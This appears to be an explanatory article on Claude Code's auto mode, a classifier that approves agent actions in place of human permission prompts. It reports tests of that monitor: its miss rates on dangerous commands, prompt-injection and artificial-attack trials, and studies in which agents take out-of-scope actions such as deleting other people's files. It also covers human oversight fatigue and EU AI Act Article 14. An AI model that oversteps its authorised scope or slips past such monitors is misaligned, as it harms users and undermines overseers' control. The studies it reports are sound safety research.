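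Five months later, on August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen something else. Customers on Enterprise plans or other business platforms still had to switch it on. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

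A default like this can improve safety even if the classifier is worse than a careful person. As a rough calculation, suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions have no prompts. Even if users caught every dangerous command in the other sessions, they would stop only 75% of the total. A classifier that ran in every session and missed 17% would stop 83%.

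But the new default didn't apply to users who had already set their own, although some of them got a one-time invitation to switch. Users with their own default could include many of those who worked without prompts and had the most to gain. The change automatically moved only people who had never chosen a mode and so were still getting prompts. Whether it made them safer depends on how carefully they had been reading those prompts.

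### Evidence from a company with a product to sell

Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also sells the product, and gains if customers can leave agents running for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic's article includes unfavorable figures, such as the 116 dangerous commands auto mode let through, but the company chose what to test and publish.

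The comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model then graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Among those in auto mode, 2.4% did.

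These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and there is good reason to think the groups differed. Anthropic recommends that people manually review changes to critical live systems, and some do. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because they include more of the work where such accidents can happen. Longer sessions in auto mode would bias the comparison in the opposite direction, since they give the agent more chances to do harm.

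The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged many harmless auto mode sessions, the share with serious harm would fall even if no one were safer. To compare the two modes fairly, Anthropic could randomly assign willing users to one or the other and count serious accidents across all their sessions.

Outside firms did some of the testing at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement didn't come just from fitting the classifier to known ones.

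Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against the newest models with no permission check. The test is therefore weak evidence for the classifier, because there were almost no successful attacks left for it to stop.

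In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), independent software developer Simon Willison writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behavior. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do damage. This has the advantage of not relying on a person's or a classifier's judgment at the moment of approval.

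### Ambiguous instructions

The least favorable results for auto mode come from outside researchers who tested a harder problem. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 routine maintenance tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. In each task, the user's goal is clear, but the request leaves open exactly what the agent may touch or how risky the action is.

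The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the answer key allowed (95% interval: 74% to 87%). This was partly because 36.8% of all the actions were of a kind that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. But even among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the answer key and blocked 31.9% of those the key allowed.

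Ji and colleagues tested the version of auto mode available in the spring, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured actions from its employees' ordinary work, while AmPermBench contains only tasks chosen for their ambiguity. The 81% is therefore a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use, but it shows that auto mode often fails when a task is ambiguous.

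In November, researchers from universities in Canada, Australia, Singapore and China repeated the test with newer software. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 legitimate ones. With numbers this small, they could not show that the classifier distinguished between the two at all. Two competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, missed 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively.

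Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the classifier had no access to it. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of project tickets but didn't say whose files they were. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%. The 67% is higher than 13 out of 24 because the classifier's results changed when they repeated the test. They also had the agents redo all the tasks with the rules included, and in 384 attempts no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

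Using a stronger model did not have the same effect. With one of Anthropic's more capable models as the classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer every time it reached the second look. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

The results from all these tests vary enormously:

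| Test of auto mode | What it had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic, with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, employees' sessions | Real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | Actions outside an unstated limit | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions outside an unstated limit, earlier version | 81% |
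| Yang and colleagues, rules added | The same actions outside a stated limit | 8% |

The classifier does well when a command is plainly dangerous or the user has stated the limits, and badly when the user has limits in mind but hasn't stated them. In the second case, the programmer has an advantage because she knows which files are hers. None of these studies measured how many of the ambiguous actions a person would have caught, so it is unclear how much of that advantage remains by the fiftieth prompt.

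If users are bad at checking individual commands but know things that the classifier doesn't, they could contribute more by stating their limits at the start. This fits the finding that users reject far more plans than commands. Stating limits would take some effort, and it might work less well in practice than in the experiment, where Yang and colleagues took complete and correct rules from the answer key. A user who writes "delete my old files" may forget to exclude files that a colleague still needs.

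### Supporting the person who approves

Other researchers would still have people approve actions, but under different conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an AI agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

They argue that users of an agent have to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces material faster than they can read it. Under this load, users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting code because it passes its tests. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. As the agent does more of the work, users also get less practice, so they become less able to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony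 of automation, because as an automated system improves, its operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

AI permission prompts add a danger that the hospital cases don't have. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training may produce agents whose requests are easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop. It is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

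They propose a long list of supports, some for companies that build agents and others for organizations that use them:

- For important decisions, ask users to record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Let the agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all the changes together.
- Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and use a miss as a signal for a break or more training.
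- Limit the length of sessions, and rotate people between tasks.
- Have people regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill.
- Separate the reviewer from the person who benefits if the agent's work goes through.

Permission prompts create a conflict because the programmer who has to check the command is also waiting for the agent to finish. The last idea addresses this conflict.

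Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree these would help, but say that tired users may not read them, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much. The third is that agents will become so well aligned with human wishes that nobody needs to supervise them. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that an agent serving many people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

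The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedies, which the paper doesn't test on people supervising agents. Breaks and rotation may not be enough. If they only restored people to their early-session performance, testers like those in Anthropic's experiment would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands. Grouping actions or asking users for a judgment first could help more. But users may dislike the extra effort, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and the Claude Code figures show how readily users remove a step that slows them down.

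Mitchell and colleagues also warn that data on reviewers' attention could become a tool for workplace surveillance or a target that people learn to meet. Hospital scanning rates became such a target, and reviewers could similarly learn to wait ten seconds before clicking "approve".

Their argument also applies to auto mode. When the classifier has blocked an agent several times, Claude Code hands the decision back to a user who may not have looked at the session for hours. That user has had less recent practice than someone who was approving every command, and now has to judge an unusually doubtful command. But users may pay more attention to a prompt that appears rarely, and only after something has gone wrong, than to the hundredth routine request. It is not yet clear which effect is larger, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning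 to study how people supervise AI systems in real settings.

### What European law asks of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

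- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. On the English children's wards, a similar two-nurse rule had become a formality.

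These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

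Article 14 would not normally cover a programmer using Claude Code even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes high-risk uses that include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, but not general help with programming. The article matters here because it relies on the same kind of human check, in settings where a mistake could keep someone from getting a job or a loan.

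In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias will do much to prevent it. They also argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the right ones. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the bias occurs at the deployer (the operator), which decides how many cases each person reviews and how quickly. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but competence is little help to someone who has to approve 200 requests in a morning.

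On paper, a permission prompt meets much of Article 14, since the user can read each request, refuse it and stop the agent. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a check would be hard to call effective if reviewers missed 86% of clearly dangerous requests. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to have trouble proving this in a particular case, because for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. Planted errors could provide some of that proof, because whoever plants the error knows the right answer.
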